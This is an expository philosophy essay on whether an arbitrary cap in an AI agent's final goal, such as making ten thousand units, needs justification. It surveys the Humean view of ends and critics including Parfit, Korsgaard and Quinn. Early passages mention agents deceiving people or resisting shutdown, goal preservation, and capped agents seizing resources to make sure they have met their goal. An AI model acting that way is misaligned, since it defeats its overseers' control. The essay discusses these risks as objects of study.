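# Does a limit on an AI's goal need a justification? The Humean reply and its critics

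## The claim that a limit on a goal needs no justification

Philosophers and AI theorists distinguish an agent's final (or terminal) goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Suppose an AI system has the final goal of making ten thousand units of some product and then stopping. One could ask why the limit is ten thousand and not nine thousand or a million. The Humean reply, which draws on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, is that the number needs no justification. On this view, an agent can use reason to work out how to get what it wants, but its final goals are not open to rational criticism.

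The example is artificial, but researchers do propose limits on the goals of AI systems. Even a harmless-looking goal can lead an agent to deceive people or resist shutdown if doing so helps it reach the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this danger with a design that gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Four concern safety, including deference and truthfulness, and the fifth is a bounded reward for doing its task. Whoever builds such an agent has to choose a bound, and may have no good answer if asked why it isn't ten per cent higher.

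### A goal with a ceiling

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. An agent's sister has pneumonia, and the agent assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives it. Penicillin is not part of the utility function. The agent wants to give the drug only because of what it believes the drug will do, and would try just as hard to keep it from her if it came to believe the drug was poison. Saving the sister is the agent's final goal, and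 giving penicillin is an instrumental one.

For the agent that makes units, a simple utility function is

U(n) = min(n, 10,000),

where n is the number of units made and "min" picks the smaller of the two values. So U(9,999) = 9,999, U(10,000) = 10,000 and U(10,001) = 10,000. The ten-thousandth unit adds one to the total and the next unit adds nothing. A number that works this way in a final goal is a cap: beyond it, more of the thing has no value for the agent.

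A cap in this sense is weaker than an instruction to stop, because the agent neither gains nor loses anything from unit 10,001. If overshooting were as bad as falling short, the agent's goal would be a two-sided target instead.

The exact size of the cap affects what the agent does. Suppose it can choose between 9,000 units for certain and a coin toss that yields 20,000 units or none. Without a cap, the toss has an expected utility of 10,000, so the agent takes it. With a cap of 10,000, the 20,000 units are worth only 10,000 and the toss is worth 5,000, so the agent takes the 9,000 units. With a cap above 18,000, it takes the toss again. Two agents that differ only in their caps can therefore choose differently when given the same offer, even if neither can justify its cap over the other's.

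An agent can often give a reason for a limit on its goal. If a customer has ordered ten thousand units, the order explains the number, but then making the units is a means to some other final goal, perhaps keeping the customer. There can also be a reason to have some cap without a reason to have this one. In the *Lifespan Dilemma*, an agent receives a long chain of offers, each giving it a vastly longer life in exchange for a tiny additional probability of dying. Taking every offer looks absurd, yet refusing seems to require either not maximising expected utility or adopting a bounded utility function. Someone persuaded by this has a reason for a bound, but that reason supports 10,000 and 10,001 equally well. A feature of an agent's goal is an arbitrary parameter if any reason the agent can give for it would equally support a different value. On the Humean reply, the limit of ten thousand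 may be arbitrary in this way, but that doesn't matter.

### The reply, step by step

Written out as an argument, the reply runs as follows.

1. The agent values the units, up to ten thousand, for their own sake and as a means to nothing further.
2. Reason can find fault with an agent's beliefs, or with the means it chooses for its ends. It has no other business with the agent's conduct.
3. The cap is part of a final end, so it is neither a belief nor a means. Therefore no rational standard condemns it.
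4. Therefore the agent owes no justification for it.
5. Therefore a reasoning agent will keep it.

The last three lines of the argument are its conclusions, called here the no-fault claim, the no-debt claim and the persistence claim. They are easy to confuse. The first two are about norms. The no-fault claim is about what counts as a rational failing, and the no-debt claim is about what an agent has to answer for. The persistence claim is a prediction about what some agent will do.

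Hardly anyone would dispute the no-fault claim if it meant only that the agent with the cap is coherent, since its utility function ranks every quantity of units against every other without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates the question of whether an agent's attitudes cohere with one another from the question of what the agent has reason to do. It gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent, but philosophers who think that reasons come from what is valuable will still say that he ought not to intend it. The dispute is over whether anything beyond coherence could count against the cap, and the Humean reply succeeds only if nothing could.

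The claim that a limit on a goal needs no justification is plausible only if it means that an agent needs no justification to be rational in holding its goal. Many philosophers treat the Humean position as the one that others must argue against. *What's Special about Humeanism* (Hubin 1999) calls it "the theory to beat" and perhaps the default. But a choice that breaks no rule of logic may still require an explanation. If a magistrate sets a fine at one figure when a slightly different one would have done as well, the person who pays may be entitled to a reason because of the magistrate's position towards them. Whether the people who built an agent owe an explanation to the people it affects is likewise a moral and political question, which Hume's view of ends does not settle.

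The persistence claim is further removed from the claim that a limit needs no justification. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote some of the early theory of advanced AI, grants in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that normative questions can matter, such as whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable. But he adds that they should not blind anyone to the possibility of a powerful system that fails every such test. Verdicts about rationality don't always match predictions about behaviour. Irrational behaviour can persist, as in the encyclopedia's example of a smoker who most wants to be healthy but keeps smoking out of habit. People also often lose a taste for dancing without anyone having refuted it, though such a taste is about as far beyond rational criticism as anything could be.

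The argument needs further premises to get from the no-fault claim to the persistence claim. It must assume that nothing except reasoning would alter the goal, which rules out accidents and later changes by the designers. It must also assume that the agent has no other goal that dropping the cap would serve, and that the cap governs the agent's conduct rather than being a line in a specification that the finished system fails to follow. Bostrom offers another premise, goal preservation, which holds that agents tend to protect their present final goals because keeping them makes it more likely that they achieve them. If this holds, it supports the persistence claim without Hume. Even then, keeping the cap would not guarantee modest behaviour, since an agent with a limited goal may find unlimited uses for resources in making sure that it has reached it.

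### Three views called Humean

Philosophers use "Humean" for "quite distinct views", as Mason (2005) puts it in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, and Hume may have held none of them. Three of these views are relevant here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) defines the *Humean theory of motivation* as the view that desires are necessary for motivation and beliefs are not sufficient. On this theory, someone who believes that a charity does good work will give only if she also wants something that giving would serve. The theory bears on the persistence claim because, if it is true, an agent that merely comes to believe that its number is arbitrary will not drop the number for that reason alone. It would also need a desire, such as a dislike of arbitrary goals. But the theory is about psychology, and someone could accept it and still hold that some desires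 are irrational.

The *Humean theory of reasons* is a theory of justification. It holds that someone has a reason to do something only if doing it serves one of her desires, and that this desire is the source of the reason. If one person likes dancing and another detests it, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for the first to go but not the second. A well-known argument connects this theory to the theory of motivation. A consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could move her to act, and nothing could move her to act without a desire, so without a desire she has no reason. Both premises have weak points, and many philosophers reject one or the other.

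The theory of reasons implies that the maker of units has no reason to change its cap unless doing so would serve something it wants. This is almost enough for the Humean reply, but there may also be rational requirements that don't depend on an agent's desires. Decision theorists, for example, require an agent's preferences to be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C), whatever it desires. A critic could accept that all reasons for action come from desires and still condemn the cap by adding a requirement that forbids arbitrary preferences.

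The Humean reply needs *instrumentalism*, the view that practical reason assesses only means to ends, never final ends themselves. In a passage that Mason quotes, Hubin says that the brute fact of what an agent basically wants is "not intrinsically rationally appraisable", and that the critics are mistaken to think it must be.

Instrumentalism is easy to confuse with what Hubin calls "pure instrumentalism", the much weaker thesis that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. That thesis leaves open where reasons for ends come from. A moralist who thinks that every end needs a justification could accept it, so it doesn't show that a limit on a goal needs none.

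A more flexible Humeanism allows some criticism of ends, provided that it comes from the agent's other ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the case of a person whose desire for leisure gets in the way of professional success, which matters more to her. She can give that desire less weight without appealing to any standard outside her own wants. A person who stopped at ten thousand of something would usually face this sort of criticism, because people want many things and the stopping point would help or hinder some of them. The imagined AI has only one final goal, so its limit can't be criticized in this way. That makes it a clean test, but also unlike most agents anyone has met.

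Even Humeans have to separate their account of what agents do from their account of what agents should do. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* responds to the objection that Humeans cannot allow for irrational action. If people always do what promises the most satisfaction of their desires, and if doing so is also what makes an action rational, then nobody ever acts irrationally. The paper avoids this result by measuring desire differently in the two accounts. A desire's force at the moment explains what a person does, while its standing strength determines what it would be rational to do. A vivid sight or thought can push the force well above the strength, so a person can act irrationally.

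### Who disagrees, and where

*Rationalism about ends* is the view that some final ends are irrational, or unsupported by reasons, whatever the agent wants. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon defend versions of it. They hold that some truths about what people have reason to do don't depend on anyone's desires, and that an end can conflict with those truths. On this view, "why ten thousand?" is a fair question, and "I just want it" may be a poor answer.

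The *Kantian view*, whose best-known recent defender is Christine Korsgaard, starts from the agent rather than from such independent truths. Anyone who acts for reasons must be able to endorse their ends on reflection, under principles that come from agency itself. Korsgaard also argues that instrumentalism cannot stand on its own, because the demand to take the means to an end has no authority unless there is a reason to pursue the end. Warren Quinn makes a similar point without the Kantian account of agency. If merely adopting an end created reasons to pursue it, people could create reasons out of nothing.

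Seven cases test the reply. The first, Hume's remark about preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, contains the original argument for putting ends beyond criticism. Parfit's altruist, whose concern for others stops at one mile, bears on whether an arbitrary line makes an end irrational. Korsgaard's patient, who refuses injections, bears on whether an agent can use means at all without judging its ends. A paperclip maker that understands ethics introduces Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The case of Gandhi and the murder pill concerns whether having a goal gives an agent a reason to keep it. A calculation about an agent that wants exactly thirty-two paperclips tests whether a limit survives the agent's own planning. The last case is a group of experiments in which researchers gave language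 models a number or a value to hold.

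## Hume's scratched finger: why ends might be beyond criticism

The idea that reason cannot judge final ends is famous mostly because of a few pages that Hume published in 1739. Most earlier moral philosophers thought that reason and passion compete to control a person's conduct, and that a virtuous person follows reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued instead that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant anything that moves people to act, including calm desires such as the love of life and kindness to children.

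### Why a preference cannot be false

Hume's first argument is that reason alone cannot motivate action. Reasoning, he says, is either demonstrative, as in mathematics, or a matter of learning from experience what causes what. Mathematics alone motivates nobody. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what the total will do for him when he pays a debt or goes to market. Knowledge of causes tells people how to get or avoid things, which matters only if they already care about those things. So the impulse to act always comes from something other than reason, and reason only directs it. Hume adds that only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion, and since reason supplies no impulses, it cannot do this. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

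His second argument is about truth, and the Humean reply depends on it more than on the first. A belief represents something, and is false if the thing is otherwise. A passion, according to Hume, represents nothing. His anger is simply a condition he is in, and it refers to other things no more than his thirst or his height does. Reason deals only in truth and falsehood, and only something that represents can conflict with the truth, so a passion cannot be contrary to reason. He concludes that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to accept his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he himself admits is the lesser good.

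That last example is the most like a capped goal. An agent that stops at ten thousand units when it could have had twenty thousand gives both quantities the same value in its utility function, though it may seem to be settling for less. Even if it agreed that twenty thousand was better, Hume would not call its choice contrary to reason.

Hume says that when a passion involves no false judgement, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" it. The argument that protects the cap from rational condemnation therefore also denies it rational support, and anyone who defends ten thousand as a reasonable number is no longer following Hume. The cap can still be criticised in other ways. In Hume's moral theory, blame comes from sentiment. People feel disapproval when they consider an act of cruelty or ingratitude, and they could feel the same about an agent's number or about whoever chose it.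 Hume would deny only that they had found a mistake in anyone's reasoning.

Hume also has an explanation of why a strange goal seems unreasonable. Calm passions cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. Someone who finds it irrational to stop at exactly ten thousand may just have a calm dislike of arbitrary stopping points. But this explanation works only if Hume is right about ends. A rationalist about ends would say that the calm feeling is what it is like to recognise a reason.

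The second argument has two doubtful premises. One is that passions represent nothing. This is hard to believe of the desire for ten thousand units, which is plainly about units and a number. *Was Hume a Humean?* (Millgram 1995) traces the premise to Hume's theory that mental contents are something like pictures, which resemble what they are about. Without that theory, there is much less reason to accept the premise.

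Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, describe how Humeans usually repair this premise. If someone believes there is water in her glass when there is none, her belief is false, but if she wants there to be water in it, her desire is only unsatisfied, and there need be nothing wrong with it. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires move people to change it. Copp and Sobel doubt that this difference in "direction of fit" is enough to explain what desires are, but it is enough to support Hume's point here. For example, the fact that a factory has made no units yet is no evidence against a goal of making ten thousand.

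The other doubtful premise is that reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood. Millgram points out that anyone who thinks people can also reason correctly about what to do would not grant this. Hume treats all reasoning as either mathematical or empirical without showing that practical reasoning isn't a third kind. The argument shows what follows if reason has only these tasks, but it gives a rationalist about ends little cause to accept that premise.

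### Two ways in which a cap could still be unreasonable

Hume allows that people can call a passion unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, he insists, the fault lies strictly in the judgement, and the passion is called unreasonable only because of that judgement.

Suppose a company forecasts that it will sell ten thousand units, but the forecast contains an arithmetical error and customers want only six thousand. One kind of agent wants to meet demand, believes the forecast and sets out to make ten thousand. If someone shows it the corrected forecast, it should lower its target to six thousand, because ten thousand was never part of its final goal. Similarly, Hume says he may long for a fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent, but his longing ceases once someone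 convinces him that it won't.

Suppose instead that the designers read the faulty forecast and write ten thousand into the final goal, as U(n) = min(n, 10,000). This agent wants the units whether or not anyone will buy them. It can learn something about its designers from the corrected forecast, but Hume's exception does not apply to its goal, which does not rest on any belief about demand. The exception does apply to the designers' choice of ten thousand, which is open to criticism because they based it on a false belief, and they have reason to change it.

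The exception for insufficient means works similarly. If the agent stops at 9,400 because its counter is faulty, we can criticise its counting, but in doing so we take the cap for granted. The cap may itself be a means for the designers, however. Perhaps they wanted an agent that would not take over resources without limit and thought a limited goal would ensure this. If the agent keeps acquiring resources to make sure it has reached its number, they chose insufficient means, and their decision was unreasonable on Hume's own terms.

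Most of the numbers in people's goals depend on beliefs, so these exceptions apply much more widely than the scratched finger example suggests. Hume's argument fully protects a number from criticism only when the number doesn't depend on any belief.

### Where the questions stop

Hume later gave a different argument, which does not depend on whether passions represent anything. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, that he works for money and that money buys pleasure, and there too his reasons end. Hume argues that they must end somewhere, because people cannot want each thing for the sake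 of another for ever. Something has to be desirable "on its own account".

If we set aside circular chains of reasons, this shows that people want some things for no further reason. It does not show which things these are, or that every feature of them is exempt from questions.

We can ask the maker of units two questions. The first, "Why do you want units?", is a request for a further purpose that the units would serve. Such requests have to end somewhere, and they may as well end here. The second, "Why ten thousand and not nine thousand?", is a request for what makes the difference between two goals that are otherwise alike, not for a further purpose. A woman who eats ice cream purely for pleasure may have nothing to say about why she wants pleasure, but she can easily say that she stops at two scoops because a third would make her queasy. The question of how much still applies even though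 pleasure is her ultimate end. In Hume's own examples, too, something else settles the amount. How much exercise the man should take depends on his health, how much money he needs depends on what his pleasures cost, and the merchant's total matters for what it will buy.

A defender of the cap could reply that the agent's end is the whole utility function, not units with a limit added. An agent with U(n) = n values each further unit as much as the last, and it is no better able to justify having no limit than the capped agent is to justify its particular limit. This reply is fair, because nothing in Hume's argument makes an unlimited goal the default that needs no explanation. But the same reply would defend any other function equally well, including one that counts only the units made on odd-numbered days.

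Hume required more than that the chain of reasons end somewhere. The thing at the end must be desirable "because of its immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". Nobody asks a man to explain his hatred of pain, because everybody feels it. Some numbers also please people directly. A batsman on 99 cares far more about his next run than about the one after it, and somebody might take the same pleasure in a round ten thousand, though probably not in 9,973. If so, the number meets Hume's condition as well as the end does. A machine without feelings does not meet it, and Hume was writing about "the ultimate ends of human actions". For such a machine, the regress argument shows only that its reasons must end somewhere.

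### Did Hume think that means could be irrational?

The Humean reply exempts an agent's ends from criticism, but not its means. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself allowed criticism of means, and Millgram thinks he did not. Hume concludes in the *Treatise* that reasoning does not produce or prevent volition, and his argument makes no exception for reasoning about means. Millgram gives the example of someone who wants a persimmon because he expects it to taste delicious, and then learns that it is unripe and will taste of chalk. Most people would stop wanting it, but on Millgram's reading of Hume that is only a fact about human psychology, and a person who went on wanting it would be making no mistake. The same is true of a person who wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, but still doesn't come to want to fetch it. On this reading,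 reason supplies information but does not determine how the passions respond to it. Millgram leaves the later appendix out of his account, partly because he thinks Hume may have changed his mind on some of these issues.

Korsgaard also reads Hume as a sceptic about practical reason as a whole. Mason sets out two of her arguments. The first is that Hume recognises only causal necessity, so he can say that wanting an end causes people to take the means, but not that it requires them to. The second is that Hume seems to identify what a person wants most with what she actually does. If so, nobody can fail to pursue her own ends, and a principle that nobody can break gives no guidance. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that Hume held this view. One of Hume's two exceptions describes people who choose means insufficient for their ends, which would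 make no sense if their ends were simply whatever they did.

Elizabeth Radcliffe defends the view that Hume was an instrumentalist of a sort. In her example, as Mason reports it, a woman's displeasure at cruelty leads her to believe that she ought not to be cruel. She works out that talking about her success in front of a certain friend would be cruel, and concludes that she ought not to do it. Her reasoning serves action, but on this account a woman who reached the same conclusion and boasted anyway would be failing in virtue rather than rationality. Mason thinks this is about as good a case as anyone can make for the instrumentalist reading. She also stresses that Hume was arguing against Samuel Clarke, who held that reason perceives moral facts that bind everyone, and William Wollaston, who held that immoral actions are a kind of false assertion. Hume could deny that reason in their sense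 governs conduct without denying that people can think well or badly about what to do.

If Hume was a sceptic, the claim that the cap involves no rational fault is true but nearly worthless, because nothing else would involve one either. An agent that wants ten thousand units, knows how to make them and idly makes none would be as free of rational fault as one that makes them all. A defender of the cap who wants to criticise bad means but not ends themselves needs an argument for treating the two differently. Millgram remarks that such arguments are hard to come by, and that philosophers may feel the lack less because they assume Hume has already supplied one.

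### Ends without grounds

Hubin starts from three claims that Humeans seem to accept. The first is that practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends. The second is that ends cannot provide reasons for other things unless there are reasons for the ends. The third is that ends in themselves cannot be rationally evaluated. Together these imply that practical reason endorses nothing at all. Critics such as Korsgaard and Quinn conclude that the Humean must admit reasons for ends, but Hubin gives up the second claim instead.

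Hubin draws an analogy with law. A statute is valid if lawmakers enacted it under a more basic rule, that rule may be valid because of a still more basic one, and so on up to a fundamental rule. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that the fundamental rule had to be valid too, and said that its validity is "presupposed". H. L. A. Hart answered that the fundamental rule is neither valid nor invalid. People accept it as a matter of social fact, and to call any other law valid is to say that it satisfies this rule. Hart compared the rule to the standard metre bar in Paris. It would be odd to say that people assume but cannot prove that the bar is a metre long, because they measure other things against it. Hubin thinks an agent's ultimate ends are like this. They are facts about its psychology, and for an action to be rationally advisable simply is for it to stand in the right relation to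 them.

On Hubin's theory, asking whether ten thousand, the agent's cap, is the rationally correct number for it to want is like asking whether the standard metre bar is really a metre long. But we can sensibly ask why anyone chose that length. French scientists in the 1790s defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. We can also ask the agent's designers why they chose ten thousand, and nothing in Hubin's theory excuses them from answering.

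Hubin acknowledges that, in his sense, saying someone has a reason to do something means only that doing it would serve her ends. Saying this is not recommending the action, and he says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. So outsiders who learn that stopping at ten thousand is rationally advisable for the agent still don't know whether to welcome the agent's stopping.

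He also accepts that some of an agent's ends can count against another. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She knows that this is hopeless, but as long as she wants it, she keeps spending time and effort on it that her other ends need. She therefore has a reason to get rid of the desire, if she can do so without too much sacrifice.

Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, went further in allowing agents to revise their ends from within. In his essay "Internal and External Reasons" he held that someone has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from her existing motivations, which include her desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional response. A sound route corrects mistakes of fact, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no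 reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Besides finding means to their ends, people deliberate about how to combine several aims, which of them matters most, and what would count as, say, an entertaining evening. They can also imagine what an outcome would really be like. Someone can gain or lose an end in all these ways, provided that her thinking starts from something she already cares about.

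Suppose a runner plans to stop after fifty marathons. She then realises that she would miss running them, or remembers that she chose fifty to match a brother with whom she no longer competes. Either way, she may drop the number without appealing to any standard outside her own concerns. The maker of units has only one final goal, so it has no other concern that could lead it to a different number. A critic might answer that any rational deliberator must dislike arbitrary distinctions, so every agent has that motivation. Williams faced a similar argument from Kantians, who said that every rational deliberator accepts the constraints of morality. Mason quotes his answer: if that is so, morality does give everyone reasons, "But there has to be an argument for that conclusion." The claim that every rational agent dislikes arbitrary numbers needs an argument too.

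Whether these defences are plausible depends on how much the notion of an end includes, as Fehige (2001) observes in *Instrumentalism*. On his account, a state of affairs is dear to someone if she would be pleased to imagine it fully and vividly. Desires are, roughly, pleasant thoughts. Since drugs, dreams, low spirits and habit can distort her reaction, he suggests asking how she would feel when calm, sober and undisturbed, and whether the thought of the thing would make her happier than the thought of its opposite.

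A sharp cap has trouble passing this test. Someone who says she wants ten thousand of something may find, on calm reflection, that the thought gives her no pleasure. If so, it was never an end in Fehige's sense, and the doctrine that ends are beyond criticism doesn't protect it. Even if the thought does please her, her pleasure would have to grow up to the ten-thousandth item and then stop growing, and hardly anyone can picture the difference between ten thousand items and ten thousand and one. A machine that felt nothing would have no ends on this account.

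### Mud, radios and blades of grass

The maker of units may therefore be a poor example of a creature with desires. Several philosophers have argued that a bare tendency to pursue something is no reason to pursue it. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything; he just wants it. A listener would naturally try to find out what he sees in it, such as whether it stands for something, is delightful in some way, or would simply give him something of his own. Anscombe holds that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good" (quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). He may be wrong to think that the mud has the good quality, but the quality must really be a form of good.

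Anscombe's point is about what makes talk of wanting intelligible, not whether a want is rational. Her test is also fairly easy to pass. "I like to finish on a round number" would be enough, at least from a person. But if the agent can only repeat that its goal is ten thousand, it is in the same position as the man with the mud.

In Quinn's example, nobody even claims to want anything. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn says this state may help explain what he does, but gives him no reason to do it.

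Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with Quinn and try to explain why he is right. They specify that the man acts on his beliefs rather than twitching. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes they will explode. But he feels no attraction to turning them on. If he reflects, he will find that he doesn't enjoy turning them on and that it benefits nobody. The mere fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. Smithies and Weiss hold that someone has a reason only if reflection would make it rational for her to believe she has it, so the man has no reason to turn on radios. They conclude that he has no desire to, either. In their view, desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attracted to things.

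Copp and Sobel think Quinn has not told us enough about the man. Perhaps his arm shoots out and his fingers close on the knob whenever he passes a radio. In that case he no more wants to turn it on than people want to blink, and a Humean can agree. But perhaps he also thinks about radios, plans how to get at them and objects when someone stands in his way. Then he does want to turn them on, much as a small child wants a cuddle from its mother without thinking that cuddles are good.

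T. M. Scanlon, whose use of the example Copp and Sobel criticise, thinks the man whose arm shoots out lacks a tendency to see something as a reason. They test this by adding such a tendency, so that he keeps thinking how nice it would be if all the radios were on. In their view, he has acquired an obsessive thought to go with his compulsion, possibly from a brain tumour, and he could still sincerely deny that he wants the radios on. They conclude that he lacked a rich enough set of dispositions.

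The two papers disagree most sharply about a being that plans, persists and objects to obstacles but feels nothing, and a capable AI system with a capped goal might be such a being. Smithies and Weiss accept that motivation doesn't require feeling, but deny that motivation without any disposition to feel provides reasons. Copp and Sobel's account seems to allow that such a being has desires. Part of the argument from reflection fits machines poorly. Smithies and Weiss say that Quinn's radio man can discover his tendency only by watching what he does, whereas a program might be able to read its own utility function. Their point that a tendency to act is no argument for acting still applies to machines. Hubin agrees with them about mere tendencies, since people who tend to doze off in meetings don't thereby value doing so. But he suspects that no richer psychological state would have satisfied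 Quinn either. If so, the radio example is only another version of the complaint that ends need grounds, which Hubin has already answered.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) imagines a man who is much easier to defend than the man with the radios, because he enjoys what he does. His only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns, though he is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to follow. He would first look for other explanations, such as that the man counts grass to avoid people. But if the man enjoys nothing else and cannot change, Rawls accepts that a life built around counting grass is rational for him, and that counting grass is therefore his good. The example defends odd activities better than arbitrary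 numbers, though, because the edges of the lawn determine when he has finished.

A threshold stored in a computer could resemble any of these cases, depending on the system around it. The simplest such program keeps a count and switches off the production line when the count reaches 10,000. This is even less like a desire than the arm that shoots out. The number is a setting, like the temperature on a thermostat, rather than an end, so Hume's argument does not apply to it, and whoever set it can be asked why they chose 10,000.

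The agent with U(n) = min(n, 10,000) is more complicated, because the limit affects its choices among plans and gambles long before it has made 10,000 units. It resembles the radio man in Copp and Sobel's fuller version of the case. It would resemble the grass-counter only if it also enjoyed something about making the units, and we cannot tell from its utility function whether it does.

Quinn's objection applies more strongly to the agent's wanting units than to its cap. Past the cap, the agent merely lacks interest in more units, and people don't usually need a reason for lacking an interest, such as not wanting to count grass. A two-sided target is harder to defend this way, because an agent that has one is against unit 10,001 and someone can ask why. Even the simple cap leaves unexplained why the agent cares about unit 10,000 but not the next one, which is exactly like it.

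## Parfit's altruist who stops at one mile: whether an arbitrary line makes an end irrational

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some concerns with an arbitrary cut-off are irrational even when the person who has them makes no mistake about the facts. In "The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he invented several people whose concern stops at a line. If he is right, some final ends are open to rational criticism, so the Humean reply is wrong as a general doctrine. Whether a capped goal is open to the same criticism depends on what exactly makes these people's concerns irrational.

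### The mile and the Tuesday

Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist cares greatly about the well-being of everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. When a fire or flood strikes people within the mile, he gives generously to a fund for them, but he gives nothing to people in the same trouble a mile and a quarter away. Parfit adds that the man really does care much less about suffering beyond the mile and isn't just following a policy. Someone who cared about everybody but couldn't afford to help them all might sensibly decide to give only within a mile, since he has to stop somewhere.

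Parfit thinks it is irrational for a man to care greatly about a stranger just under a mile away and hardly at all about one just over a mile away, because the extra distance is no reason to care less. He does not think it irrational to care more about one's own community, or to care equally about everyone. Caring about nobody is deplorable, he says, but it may not be irrational either.

The other man is a hedonist who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, even though on a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone does. Parfit stipulates that the man knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Other people can sometimes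 defend choosing the worse of two pains, perhaps as a penance or to toughen themselves. This man has no such defence, and Parfit concludes that "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

Parfit expects some readers to object that the Tuesday man is too bizarre to discuss, so he also describes someone closer to ordinary people. Many of us care less about a pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines a man who does this more crudely, giving full weight to the next twelve months and half weight to everything after that. Offered two weeks of pain eleven months from now or three weeks of pain thirteen months from now, he chooses the three weeks, because he counts them as only one and a half. Parfit thinks caring less about the further future is perhaps defensible, but he finds it hard to believe that a pain 53 weeks away could rationally matter half as much as the same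 pain 52 weeks away.

Parfit concludes from these cases that a concern is irrational if it treats equally bad pains, or equally good pleasures, differently because of a "purely positional" property that draws an arbitrary line. The pains themselves don't differ, and the person cares less about some of them only because of where or when they happen.

The principle is narrower than it may sound. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. He also exempts tastes. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many people who cannot bear the squeak of chalk don't mind very similar squeaks, but none of them is making a mistake. He doesn't condemn harmless whims either. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who comes to want parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent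 whim, but says that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one.

### What the cases show about desire-based views

Most philosophers who hold that reasons come from desires also hold that no desire is irrational in itself. Parfit points out that someone could accept a version of the first claim and reject the second. He calls the resulting view the Critical Present-aim Theory, which holds that people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil those of their desires that are not irrational.

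The Tuesday man is a counterexample to the claim that no desire is irrational in itself. He has all the facts and takes efficient means to what he wants, so he is not irrational on a theory that assesses only beliefs and means. Hume argues that reasoning deals only with truth and falsehood. Parfit answers that there are also reasons for acting, and that a desire can be irrational simply because it provides no such reason. A committed Humean will deny this, so Parfit has to rely on examples like the Tuesday man to persuade.

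A Humean could reply that nobody who thought clearly would have such a concern. Parfit first answers this reply in the case of a man who has a Doomsday Machine and prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger. If the Humean defines clear thinking so that it excludes this preference, he has already assumed that the preference is irrational. If he is only predicting that clear thinkers won't have it, the prediction is hard to check. Even if it were true, a complete theory of rationality should still explain what would be wrong with someone who did have it.

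In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit later abandoned the compromise and held that desires provide no reasons at all. He thought the facts that make an aim worth achieving give people a reason both to have the aim and to pursue it. He also thought that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having desires, and that theories that start from desires cannot recognise these.

The weak point in Parfit's principle, as he knew, is that people readily accept some purely positional distinctions. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit considers the argument that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. He calls this an excellent argument but a two-edged sword, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. Anyone who uses the argument against caring less about the distant future must explain why it doesn't also forbid caring more about oneself.

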